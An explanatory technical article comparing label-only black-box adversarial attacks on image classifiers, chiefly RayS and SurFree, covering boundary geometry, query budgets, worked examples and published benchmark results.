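# Black-box adversarial attacks that see only the predicted label: RayS, SurFree and CGBA compared

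## What an attacker can learn from labels alone

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs for neural networks by following the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest.

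Most outsiders don't have a model's weights, so they can't compute its gradients, but they can still submit images and read the outputs. A label-only attack uses only the top label, the least informative output. RayS, SurFree and CGBA are label-only attacks that use a limited number of queries in different ways. RayS flips signs in a fixed set of directions, SurFree tries many random directions, and CGBA first estimates which way the classifier's decision boundary faces. All three rely on the same few facts about high-dimensional geometry.

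### Levels of access

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) distinguish three levels of attacker access in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. With score access, the attacker submits an input and receives a probability for every class. With label access, the attacker receives only the predicted class. Labels reveal much less than scores. If a small change lowers the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.93 to 0.91, an attacker with score access knows that the change helped, while one with label access sees "tiger cat" both times.

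Terminology varies between papers. NIST counts both score attacks and label attacks as black-box and calls label attacks "decision-based". *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) reserves "black-box" for attackers who see scores and uses "hard-label" for those who see only the label. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) includes attackers who see the top few labels under "decision-based", though its own attack uses only the first. An attacker can also work indirectly, by training a substitute model, building adversarial examples on it and hoping that they fool the target too. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) classes this as a transfer attack.

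The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. The attacker starts from a correctly classified picture, called the source image, and tries to change its label while altering it as little as possible. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, and Chen and colleagues define a margin S as the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. A targeted attack needs one chosen wrong label, so there S is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among all the others. In both cases an altered image succeeds exactly when S is positive, and the decision boundary is the set of images where S equals zero. An attacker who sees the scores can compute S, but one who sees only the label learns only its sign.

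### Finding the boundary

In most places, the sign of S gives the attacker no guidance. Deep inside the region that the classifier labels "tiger cat", every small change returns "tiger cat", so the attacker can't tell a useful change from a useless one. Chen and Gu start from the observation that informative clues exist only around the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. A yes-or-no answer provides a full bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and almost none when the attacker could have predicted it. From a point on a locally flat boundary, about half of all small random steps land on each side, so the label after such a step provides about one bit.

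To learn from labels, an attacker has to query very close to the boundary. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size in tests on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 pixel values, so it is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions. In such a space, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. A random step therefore moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/√d, or 1/388, of the step's length. If the image is a hundredth of a step's length from the boundary, fewer than 3 in 10,000 random steps cross it, according to a bound that Chen and colleagues use. Nearly every query then returns the same label, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

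An attacker who sees only labels can use binary search to get close to the decision boundary. The search needs one image with a wrong label, however different it looks from the source. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and a photograph of the chosen class works for a targeted one. The attacker queries the midpoint between this image and the source, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so the search takes about log2(range / tolerance) queries. It ends with a boundary point, which is an image on the wrong-label side that lies almost on the boundary.

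The right tolerance depends on what the attacker does next. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, estimates the orientation of the boundary from small random steps around the boundary point, so it must locate that point very accurately. For L2 distance (defined below), it narrows the interval to d^(−3/2) of its length. At d = 150,528 that takes 26 queries, and the L-infinity version, with d^(−2), takes 35. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs, explains that the random steps are √d times as long as the tolerance. At this d, the attacker is therefore at most about 1/388 of a step from the boundary, close enough for the steps to produce both labels. SurFree takes no such steps. Maho and colleagues stop its search after ten halvings, or sooner if the interval falls below 1% of the current distance from the source. Narrowing the interval a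 hundredfold takes only seven queries. A budget of 500 queries (the number of inputs the attacker may submit for one source image) would cover 19 searches of 26 queries or 71 of seven, if the attacker used it for nothing else.

If the line from the source crosses the boundary several times, binary search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

### Choosing a direction

The boundary radius is the distance from the source image to the boundary along a given direction. Chen and Gu restate the whole attack as a search for the direction with the smallest boundary radius. Binary search measures the radius along one direction. The three attacks differ in how they choose which directions to measure.

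A random direction is usually a poor choice for an attacker. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance r from the source. The shortest path to it runs along the normal vector, at right angles to the boundary. Along any other direction that reaches the boundary, the radius is r divided by the cosine of the angle to the normal. For a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, that cosine is typically around 1/388, so the radius is several hundred times r. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary and never reach it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) likewise report in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that line searches along random directions produce plainly visible changes, orders of magnitude larger than those of serious attacks.

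If the boundary is flat, its normal vector gives the direction of the shortest path to it. Real boundaries are curved, and curvature describes how quickly the normal vector turns as one moves along the surface. Where curvature is low, a normal measured at one boundary point is still approximately right some distance away. Maho and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the boundaries of deep networks are fairly smooth and only slightly curved, and most label-only attacks rely on this in some form.

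A model with a smooth boundary can still be hard to attack. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark that covers 29 query-based attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found the newer architectures ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They describe the boundaries of the newer pair as smoother and those of the older pair as more fragmented. The architectures also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. A plausible explanation is that a fragmented boundary leaves pockets of wrong labels close to the source image, which helps an attacker more than the loss of flatness hurts. They also found that source images far from the boundary required more queries whatever the attack, so the choice of test images affects the results too.

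### Two ways to measure a change

An attacker tries to change the image as little as possible, and the literature uses two measures of that change. L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to every value of a 3 × 224 × 224 image gives an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4.

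The conversion is exact only because every value changes by the same amount. In general the L2 distance lies between the L-infinity distance and √d times the L-infinity distance, which is a wide range when d is 150,528. An attacker could also reach an L2 distance of 19.4 by pushing only 376 of the 150,528 values from one end of the scale to the other, which gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. So a perturbation with a small L2 distance can still have a large L-infinity distance, and an attack built for one measure can perform poorly on the other.

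Published L2 distances are easier to interpret when converted to the average change per pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale of image files, which Chen and colleagues do by dividing by √d and multiplying by 255. An L2 distance of 5 on ImageNet then amounts to a little over 3 steps out of 255. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels (d = 3,072), the same distance would amount to 23 steps, a change anyone would notice. L2 distances from different image sizes therefore can't be compared directly. Some papers also use a similar name for a different quantity. Brendel and colleagues report the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, which gives numbers such as 0.0000001 for changes that others would list as a small fraction of 1.

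### Searching among smooth changes

Most of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions, so an obvious remedy is to search in fewer of them. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). An attacker can draw random amounts for only the low-frequency waves, set the rest to zero and transform back to get a random but smooth change to the image. These smooth changes form the low-frequency subspace.

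In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested how much restricting perturbations to low frequencies hinders an attack. They kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which cuts 150,528 dimensions to 2,352, and ran a strong white-box attack inside this subspace so that query limits would not affect the result. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change rose from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the L2 distance about 1.6 times as long. With only 147 dimensions left, success fell to 56%. They also added random noise of a given size to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Noise confined to the low eighth fooled the classifier most often, and noise spread over the full space least often.

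Part of the gain comes from searching fewer dimensions. If the normal vector lay wholly inside a subspace of 2,352 dimensions, a random direction in that subspace would typically have a cosine of 1/48 with it, instead of 1/388 in the full space. But the low frequencies must also contain a good share of the normal vector, because a random subspace of the same size would contain almost none of it. *QEBA* (2020), an attack that estimates the normal vector inside a low-frequency subspace, assumes that low frequencies carry most of an image's critical information, including gradients, and that high frequencies carry mostly noise.

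Later attacks discard fewer frequencies. Following QEBA and CGBA, *GSBA^K* (2025) keeps a quarter of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 9,408 dimensions, or 6.25% of the total.

Restricting the search to a subspace can also hurt. The closest adversarial example inside a subspace is never closer than the closest one overall, so the attacker accepts a possibly larger minimum distance in exchange for faster progress. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that smooth changes can be found with a less exhaustive search, but that the restriction only limits an attack that already succeeds consistently without it. Even with a small query budget, the result depends on the choice of subspace. Maho and colleagues ran SurFree on ImageNet for 1,000 queries and measured a mean L2 distance of 17.20 with no restriction, 15.35 with half of the coefficients of a whole-image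 transform, and 21.23 with a quarter of them. When they transformed each block of 8 × 8 pixels separately, as JPEG does, a quarter of the coefficients gave 9.93. The kind of transform made more difference here than the number of dimensions, so "uses a low-frequency subspace" is too vague a description for comparing two attacks.

### How papers report results

For each source image, a label-only attack produces a curve that plots the distance to the closest misclassified image found so far against the number of queries made. Papers summarise many such curves in one of three ways.

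The first way to measure an attack is to fix the number of queries and report the distance between the original and adversarial images. Chen and colleagues report the median distance over source images. Maho and colleagues report the mean, which a few images that need large changes can raise. With HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, the median L2 distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, which is an average change of less than 3 out of 255 per pixel value.

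The success rate is the share of source images for which an attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed distance and query budget. HopSkipJump, for example, succeeded on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 1,000 queries and an L-infinity distance of 8/255. A classifier's accuracy under attack is its original accuracy times one minus the success rate.

The remaining option is to fix the distance and report the mean or median number of queries needed to reach it. The success rate needs to be reported too, since an average over successful attacks leaves out the hardest images. Mahmood and Rathbun insist that, for all of these measures, results from two papers are comparable only when the papers assume the same threat model, meaning the same access, distance measure, permitted change and budget.

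### From watermark detectors to a thousand queries

Attackers faced the label-only problem long before deep learning. A digital watermark is a pattern hidden in an image, and a watermark detector answers only yes or no when checking for it. To remove the mark without spoiling the picture, an attacker has to find the smallest change that turns yes into no. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) showed that removing a watermark and evading a classifier are the same optimisation problem, with the watermark detector as a two-class classifier. The two research communities had worked in parallel without noticing the connection.

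According to Maho and colleagues, the watermarking literature from 1997 onwards already contained every ingredient of today's attacks: binary search to the boundary, gradient estimates at a boundary point, and dimension reduction. They call HopSkipJump very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, a watermarking attack published in 2006. A 2007 watermarking attack, from which SurFree openly borrows, used random directions instead of estimating the gradient, so the debate over whether to estimate the normal vector is older than the neural networks now under attack.

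The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first label-only attack to work on deep networks at the scale of ImageNet. It starts from an image with the wrong label and takes a random walk. At each step the attacker draws random noise, moves sideways at a constant distance from the source image and, if the label is still wrong, moves slightly towards the source. The attacker discards steps that restore the correct label. The step size depends on the share of sideways steps that keep the wrong label. A share of around half suggests that the boundary is flat at this scale, and if the share is much lower, the attacker takes smaller steps. The final distances were comparable to those of white-box attacks, but the attack used about 1,200,000 queries per image on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, where the white-box attack DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the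 network. Many of those queries were spent on discarded steps, whose labels also hold information about the orientation of the boundary. HopSkipJump gained its advantage by using this information.

Mahmood and Rathbun list seven new label-only attacks between March 2019 and February 2021, including RayS and SurFree. Maho and colleagues report that attacks on ImageNet went from needing around a million queries per image to tens of thousands with HopSkipJump and QEBA, and then to thousands with GeoDA, which also estimates the normal vector. They designed SurFree to use fewer than one thousand queries, a range in which no earlier label-only paper had reported ImageNet results.

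The fall from a million queries to a thousand overstates the improvement, because the two counts measure different things. Brendel and colleagues let their attack run until it stopped improving, and noted that an imperceptible change takes far fewer queries. Chen and colleagues compared that attack with HopSkipJump and Opt, an attack that estimates how the boundary radius varies with direction, on the same ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50. The table gives their median L2 distances for untargeted attacks.

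| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

After 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack reached a distance of 2.71, which is less than 2 steps out of 255 per pixel value. HopSkipJump got slightly closer with 5,000, which cuts the queries needed to reach that distance by a factor of a little over four. Guo and colleagues obtained a similar reduction by drawing the Boundary Attack's noise from low frequencies and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The gap between HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack is much wider at smaller budgets. HopSkipJump reached 9.75 after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 31.95 after 5,000. Opt was ahead of the Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but behind it at 20,000.

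Targeted attacks still needed far more queries. In the targeted version of the same test, HopSkipJump's median distance was 71.99 after 1,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000, thirteen times the untargeted distance.

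## RayS: flipping signs in a fixed set of directions

RayS searches a finite set of directions, whereas earlier label-only attacks search infinitely many. Chen and Gu wanted an attack for L-infinity distance, which most work on robust training used at the time. The earlier attacks were built for L2 distance and only later extended to L-infinity. Under L-infinity distance, there is a case for considering only changes that move every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down. RayS starts from one such pattern and improves it by flipping the signs of whole blocks of values.

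### Why search the corners

If the attacker may change each of the d pixel values by at most ε, the permitted changes form a d-dimensional cube. At its corners, every value changes by +ε or −ε.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) explains why good changes tend to be at corners. Training minimises a loss, which is high when the classifier does badly on the correct label. Close to the source image, a change δ raises the loss by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, where g is the gradient. Each term is largest when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ, so the best permitted change is a corner. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack, moves to that corner in one step.

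This argument is exact only for a linear loss. To test it on a real network, Moon and colleagues ran PGD, a white-box attack that repeats FGSM in small steps, on CIFAR-10 until it converged. Most of the resulting changes lay at corners, and ImageNet gave similar results. But PGD steps along the gradient's sign and clips anything beyond ε, which itself pushes values to their limits. Better evidence comes from another experiment, in which they searched the corners directly with a greedy method that uses the model's scores. On 100 images, this raised the loss about as much as PGD did, so restricting the search to corners made little difference, at least on that network.

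Chen and Gu apply the idea to label-only attacks by searching for the smallest boundary radius only among the directions in {−1,+1}^d. Every pixel value changes by the same amount along each of these directions, so the smallest radius also gives the smallest L-infinity change available at a corner. (Radii below are changes per pixel value, unless stated otherwise.) The set has 2^d directions, far too many to try one by one.

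### One query per flip

RayS keeps a best direction, at first all +1, and its radius, at first infinite. It then repeats these steps:

1. At stage s, cut the pixel values into 2^s blocks of equal size and flip the signs in one of them.
2. Query the image that lies at the current best radius along the new direction.
3. If the label is still correct, discard the flip and go on to the next block.
4. If the label is wrong, run a binary search for the new radius, and keep the new direction and radius.

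After the last block, the next stage begins with blocks half the size. The attack ends when the radius falls to the permitted L-infinity distance or the budget runs out.

RayS saves most of its queries through the single-query check in step 2. If the label at the current best radius is still correct, the boundary along the new direction is presumably farther away, so RayS rejects the flip after that one query without measuring the distance. Sign-OPT, a successor of Opt, had already used a similar check on small random changes to the direction, but it combined many results to estimate how the radius changes with direction, whereas RayS acts on each result immediately.

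The binary search runs between zero and the current best radius. If the model mislabels the image at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise it becomes the new lower end. Chen and Gu's released code stops when the interval is at most 0.001 in L2 distance. On ImageNet, this takes 19 queries when the starting radius is the full range of pixel values and 15 when it is 0.05.

At stage 0 the only block is the whole image, so the first flip changes every +1 to −1. The radius is still infinite and the released code clips pixel values to their valid range, so the first query is an all-black image. In an untargeted attack, the model almost always gives this image a wrong label, which gives the search a finite radius.

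Chen and Gu flip blocks because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which earlier score-based attacks had also exploited. Moon and colleagues use square blocks and split each into four, whereas a block in the RayS code is a run of consecutive values in the flattened image. The usual PyTorch layout stores one colour channel after another, each row by row, so most blocks are horizontal bands of a single colour and, later, pieces of a row. RayS draws no random numbers and has no step size to tune.

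### A worked example

In a small example, a linear classifier has four pixel values and weights w = (4, −1, 2, −3), and its label flips when the weighted sum of the changes reaches 1. Moving every value by r along a sign direction v makes that sum r(w·v), so the radius is 1/(w·v) if w·v is positive, and otherwise the ray never reaches the boundary. When v is all ones, w·v is 4 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 2 and the radius is 0.5. The table shows the search from this starting direction.

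| Stage | Values flipped | Direction tried | w·v | Label at current radius | Best radius afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | (−, −, −, −) | −2 | correct | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | (−, −, +, +) | −4 | correct | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | (+, +, −, −) | 4 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | (−, +, −, −) | −4 | correct | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | (+, −, −, −) | 6 | wrong | 0.167 |
| 2 | 3 | (+, −, +, −) | 10 | wrong | 0.1 |
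| 2 | 4 | (+, −, +, +) | 4 | correct | 0.1 |

The search took seven checks and three binary searches. RayS starts with an infinite radius and never measures the 0.5, but it accepts and rejects the same flips. The final direction has the same signs as w, and its radius is 1/(4 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.1. No change with a smaller L-infinity distance can flip this label, even one that does not lie at a corner.

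Flipping values 3 and 4 together corrected the sign of value 4, which raised w·v by 6, but made the sign of value 3 wrong, which lowered it by 4. The search needed another flip at stage 2 to correct value 3.

In a linear classifier, the effect of flipping one value's sign doesn't depend on the other signs, so one pass over the individual values finds the best corner from any starting direction that reaches the boundary. In a deep network the effects interact, and a greedy search can stop before it finds the best corner.

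### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and Gu prove a result for a simpler version of RayS, which flips one sign at a time and cycles through all of them repeatedly. Given enough queries, this version ends at a local optimum, a direction whose radius no single sign flip can reduce. The proof is that the next pass would find any flip that could still reduce the radius.

The guarantee does not cover pairs of flips that help only when made together, or changes away from the corners. It also does not limit the number of queries. Just confirming a local optimum on ImageNet takes a full pass of failed checks, or 150,528 queries. The block version, which Chen and Gu used in all their experiments, has this guarantee only if the attack runs until each block contains a single value.

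The proof also relies on the one-query check, which is reliable only when a ray crosses the boundary once. If a ray in a flipped direction enters a pocket of wrong labels close to the source and leaves it before the current best radius, the check returns the correct label and RayS discards an improvement. This could well happen on older networks such as ResNet-50, whose boundaries Zheng and colleagues describe as fragmented.

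### How far 10,000 queries go

Chen and Gu allow 10,000 queries per image. Stages 0 to 12 need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 4,096 = 8,191 checks, and at stage 12 an ImageNet block contains about 37 values, or a sixth of one row in one colour. That leaves 1,809 queries for the binary searches. At 15 queries each, this is enough for about 120 accepted flips, and an attack that accepts more runs out of queries before finishing stage 12. Reaching blocks of one value would take well over 100,000 more checks. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, about 7,000 checks cover every stage and a full pass over single values, so the attack could reach the theorem's setting.

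RayS can succeed with coarse blocks because the permitted change is large. An L-infinity distance of 0.05 on ImageNet allows an L2 distance of 19.4, while HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.84 on ResNet-50. If the boundary were flat and 0.84 away, a corner direction would reach it within the limit if its cosine with the normal vector was at least 0.84/19.4, or about 0.043. That is about 17 times the cosine of a typical random direction, but still far from perfect alignment. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different images and real boundaries are curved.

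### Results on undefended models

For each model, Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified images and stopped each attack once the change was within the permitted L-infinity distance. The table gives the success rate for untargeted attacks, followed by the median number of queries for the successful ones. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and Inception V3 is another ImageNet classifier.

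| Model | Permitted distance | RayS | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.3 | 100%, 47 | 91.2%, 154 | 62.8%, 3,187.5 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.031 | 99.8%, 343.5 | 99.7%, 714 | 60.1%, 1,649 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 99.8%, 296 | 19.9%, 183 | 36.0%, 2,434 |
| Inception V3 | 0.05 | 98.9%, 370 | 23.7%, 362 | 39.9%, 1,625 |

On ResNet-50, RayS had succeeded on about half of all images after 296 queries, while HopSkipJump had not reached 20% after 10,000. HopSkipJump's median query count is lower, at 183 against 296 for RayS, but it covers only the easiest fifth of the images. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded almost as often as RayS, but its median query count was about twice as high. The large difference in success appears only on ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many dimensions.

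An attack that ends after 296 queries can't have got past stage 8, where each block contains 588 values. So in a typical success on ResNet-50, RayS never flipped the signs of a block smaller than about two and a half rows of one colour channel. White-box PGD succeeded on every image in all four tests, so these distance limits are generous. The rival attacks were also being used outside the L2 setting they were designed for, as Chen and Gu point out for Sign-OPT.

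RayS does much worse when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset with at most 5,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 3.0% of images from CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and none from ImageNet, even with a permitted distance of 0.2 on ImageNet. HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5% of ImageNet images, but it started from a picture of the target class, which RayS cannot use.

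Until some direction reaches the target class, the best radius stays infinite and RayS has nothing to improve. In the released code, every query during this phase is an image of saturated colour bands, and the attack can progress only if the classifier assigns one of them to the target class. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by generating sets of 200 RayS directions and testing each direction at 200 radii. On CIFAR-10, 72% of the sets contained a direction that reached the target class, compared with 6% on ImageNet.

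### Comparing directions without measuring them

Each time RayS accepts a flip, it measures the new radius almost exactly, but the next accepted flip makes that measurement obsolete. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) consider most of this precision wasted. Early in an attack, the radii are far above the permitted distance, so the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better, not the exact radius of each.

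Wang and colleagues estimate that RayS spends 10 queries on an average binary search. The released code searches further, to a tolerance of 0.001 in L2 distance, which on ImageNet is less than a thousandth of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

ADBA uses the same corners and blocks as RayS but handles two neighbouring blocks at a time. Flipping each block separately gives two candidate directions, and ADBA queries both at the current best radius. If both labels are correct, it keeps the old direction. If only one is wrong, that candidate becomes the new best direction without ADBA measuring its radius. If both are wrong, ADBA tries both candidates at half the radius and continues as in a binary search until it finds a radius where only one label is wrong. If the remaining interval becomes narrower than 0.002, it treats the candidates as equal and takes the first.

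In the four-value example, suppose ADBA starts from all ones with a stored radius of 1. The first pair is (−, −, +, +) and (+, +, −, −), and only the second candidate gets a wrong label at that radius. The next pair leads to (+, −, −, −), and the third leads to (+, −, +, −), which is the best corner. ADBA finds it in six queries without a binary search. But its stored radius is still 1, ten times the true value, because the two candidates in a pair never both got a wrong label. The stored radius is only an upper bound, and an attack counts as successful only when that bound falls to the permitted distance.

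ADBA can also replace a direction with a slightly worse one, because its bound is loose and it may choose any candidate that works at the stored radius. Wang and colleagues tried comparing the chosen candidate with the old direction as well, and found that this doubled the queries for little improvement. When both flips in a pair would help, ADBA keeps one and drops the other.

A variant called ADBA-md chooses the shared radius most likely to separate the two candidates. Suppose the boundary of each candidate lies within the shared radius with probability a, independently of the other. The radius then separates the two with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of one half when a is one half. The best choice is therefore the median of the radius distribution, which Wang and colleagues approximate with a fitted curve. Separating a pair then takes two attempts on average, or four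 queries at two per attempt.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the two candidates have the same signs everywhere outside the two blocks. In the experiments, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair, and plain ADBA averaged 4.3 to 4.8. These averages include the pairs that ADBA rejects after two queries, so they don't confirm the estimate of four for pairs that need separating.

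Wang and colleagues reran RayS on six ImageNet models, with 1,000 images each, a permitted distance of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of the images, with a median of 295 to 721 queries, depending on the model. ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% to 100%, with a median of 115 to 273 queries, less than half that of RayS on every model. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the two versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

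In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, RayS needed a median of 721 queries to attack ResNet-50, compared with 296 in Chen and Gu's test at the same permitted distance. Wang and colleagues used the latest available weights for the model, which may explain the difference, but they also drew a different sample of images.

### Does RayS recover the gradient's sign?

In the linear example, RayS ended at the signs of w, which is the corner that FGSM would have chosen with full access. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that the block version of RayS does approximately the same in deep networks. If v is the final direction and g the gradient of the loss at the source image, their theorem states

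sign(g) · v ≥ (‖g‖₁ / G) × (1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of values where the two signs agree, minus the number where they differ. On the right, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient values and G is an upper limit on the largest of them. The term ϖ is the total selection error. At each stage RayS may choose a block with less influence (a smaller sum of absolute gradient values) than the best one available. Liu and colleagues add up these shortfalls over all stages, 18 on ImageNet, and divide by ‖g‖₁.

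If all gradient values have the same size and there is no selection error, the right side equals d and every sign must be correct. But gradients are usually uneven, and if the average size is a twentieth of the largest, the theorem guarantees agreement on only 52.5% of the signs, even with perfect selection.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- The loss is smooth enough for the gradient to predict the effect of small changes.
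- Flipping a block changes the loss by at most a constant times the number of values in it.
- The boundary is locally flat, so a direction with a short radius is also one along which the loss rises quickly. This is how measurements of the radius can stand in for the loss.
- At each stage, RayS approximately selects the block with the most influence.

The fourth assumption is very close to the conclusion, and the supporting argument has a gap. Liu and colleagues show that a block's influence limits how much flipping it can change the loss, but then they assume that the change always grows with the influence, which doesn't follow. In the four-value example, the blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4} both have an influence of 5. Starting from all ones, flipping the first lowers w·v by 6 and flipping the second raises it by 2, because the effect depends on how the signs combine within each block.

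RayS also accepts every flip that shortens the radius, whereas the theorem assumes that it selects the best block of each stage. The proof treats the signs that RayS hasn't selected as random, so that they cancel on average, but they actually keep their starting values. The theorem therefore describes what would follow if RayS chose its blocks well, but doesn't establish whether it does.

Liu and colleagues give a separate theorem for the version that flips single values, but it models the search as independent draws of random corners, which is not how RayS works. Its bound requires about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws for a 50% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient on CIFAR-10.

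Their measurements are stronger evidence than the theorems. They tracked the cosine between the RayS direction and the gradient's sign over 1,000 ImageNet images, and found that it rises slowly as the attack proceeds. Liu and colleagues attribute the slowness to what they call gain cancellation, the effect by which values 3 and 4 worked against each other in the example. They also measured the runs of equal signs around the largest 2% of gradient values, which averaged about one value in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and about two in vision transformers. The similarity between neighbouring gradients, the reason for flipping blocks, is therefore weakest where the gradient is largest, and a block of 37 values is much too coarse to follow those signs.

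## SurFree: spending every query on a new direction

Unlike RayS, SurFree minimises L2 distance (all distances in this section are L2) and draws its directions at random. Its name is short for "surrogate-free", because it uses no substitute model, reconstructed score or estimated gradient. Maho and colleagues call each of these a surrogate because it stands in for information the attacker lacks.

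### Queries that bring no progress

HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA use most of their queries to estimate the normal vector, and the adversarial example doesn't improve while an estimate runs. When Maho and colleagues plotted distance against queries, the curves of these attacks showed long plateaus. Earlier papers had plotted distance against iterations, which hides the plateaus. They remain in an average over 350 images because each attack runs its estimates at the same query counts for every image.

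The number of queries HopSkipJump uses per estimate grows with the square root of the iteration number. If the first estimate takes 100 queries, the next two take 141 and 173, for a total of 414 before any binary searches. At 26 queries per search, 500 queries allow about three improvements to the image. GeoDA uses about 40% more queries for each new estimate.

Maho and colleagues also argue that the number of queries HopSkipJump uses for each gradient estimate has little effect on how fast it converges. With fewer queries, the estimate is less accurate and each move gains less, but the moves come more often. They therefore drop the estimates and use those queries to try more directions. The argument is only a heuristic and needs testing by experiment, because the two effects could cancel over a range of query numbers but not at zero.

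### The geometry in one plane

Suppose the attacker has a boundary point B at distance R from the source image O. Let u be the direction from O to B, and let v be a random direction at right angles to u, both of length 1. Together, O, u and v define a plane, and SurFree looks for a closer adversarial example only in that plane. Every point z in it has some distance from O and some angle θ to u:

z = O + R(1 − α)(cos θ · u + sin θ · v).

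Here α is the share of the distance the attacker would save by moving from B to z. The attacker wants α to be large, but z must still get a wrong label.

Now assume that the boundary is flat, so that it crosses the plane in a straight line through B. The normal to this line makes an angle ψ with u, which the attacker doesn't know. A point gets a wrong label if it lies at least as far along the normal as B does. B lies R cos ψ along it and z lies R(1 − α) cos(θ − ψ), so the condition is

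(1 − α) cos(θ − ψ) ≥ cos ψ.

For positive θ, dividing by cos ψ and rearranging gives

tan ψ ≥ (1 − (1 − α) cos θ) / ((1 − α) sin θ).

The left side now depends only on the unknown angle ψ, and the right side only on quantities the attacker chooses. For any saving α, the attacker should pick the θ that minimizes the right side, because the condition then holds for the widest range of ψ. Setting the derivative to zero gives cos θ = 1 − α, which turns the right side into tan θ and reduces the condition to θ ≤ ψ. Negative angles work the same way on the other side of u.

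### Why the best point lies on a circle

The coupling puts the test point for angle θ at distance R cos θ from the source. At 0° the test point is B, and at 90° it is O. The test points for the angles in between, on both sides of u, form a circle whose diameter is the segment from O to B.

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) gives a shorter argument for the circle. The closest point to O on a straight boundary is the foot of the perpendicular from O. The lines from that point to O and B meet at a right angle, and every point with this property lies on the circle with diameter OB. So whichever way the boundary runs through B, its closest point to O is on this circle, at angle ψ and distance R cos ψ.

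If the boundary is flat, the label changes only once along each half of the circle. On the side where the boundary comes closer to the source, every angle up to ψ gives a wrong label and every larger angle gives the correct one. Binary search along the arc therefore finds the best point in the plane. CGBA searches along the same kind of semicircle, but it first estimates the normal vector and uses it to choose the plane.

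### From one plane to the whole image space

A random plane usually contains very little of the boundary's full normal vector, so the attack has to repeat the search with new directions. Maho and colleagues show that on a flat boundary, a complete set of mutually perpendicular directions leads to the closest adversarial example. An ImageNet picture would require 150,527 directions, so in practice fast early progress matters more than this guarantee.

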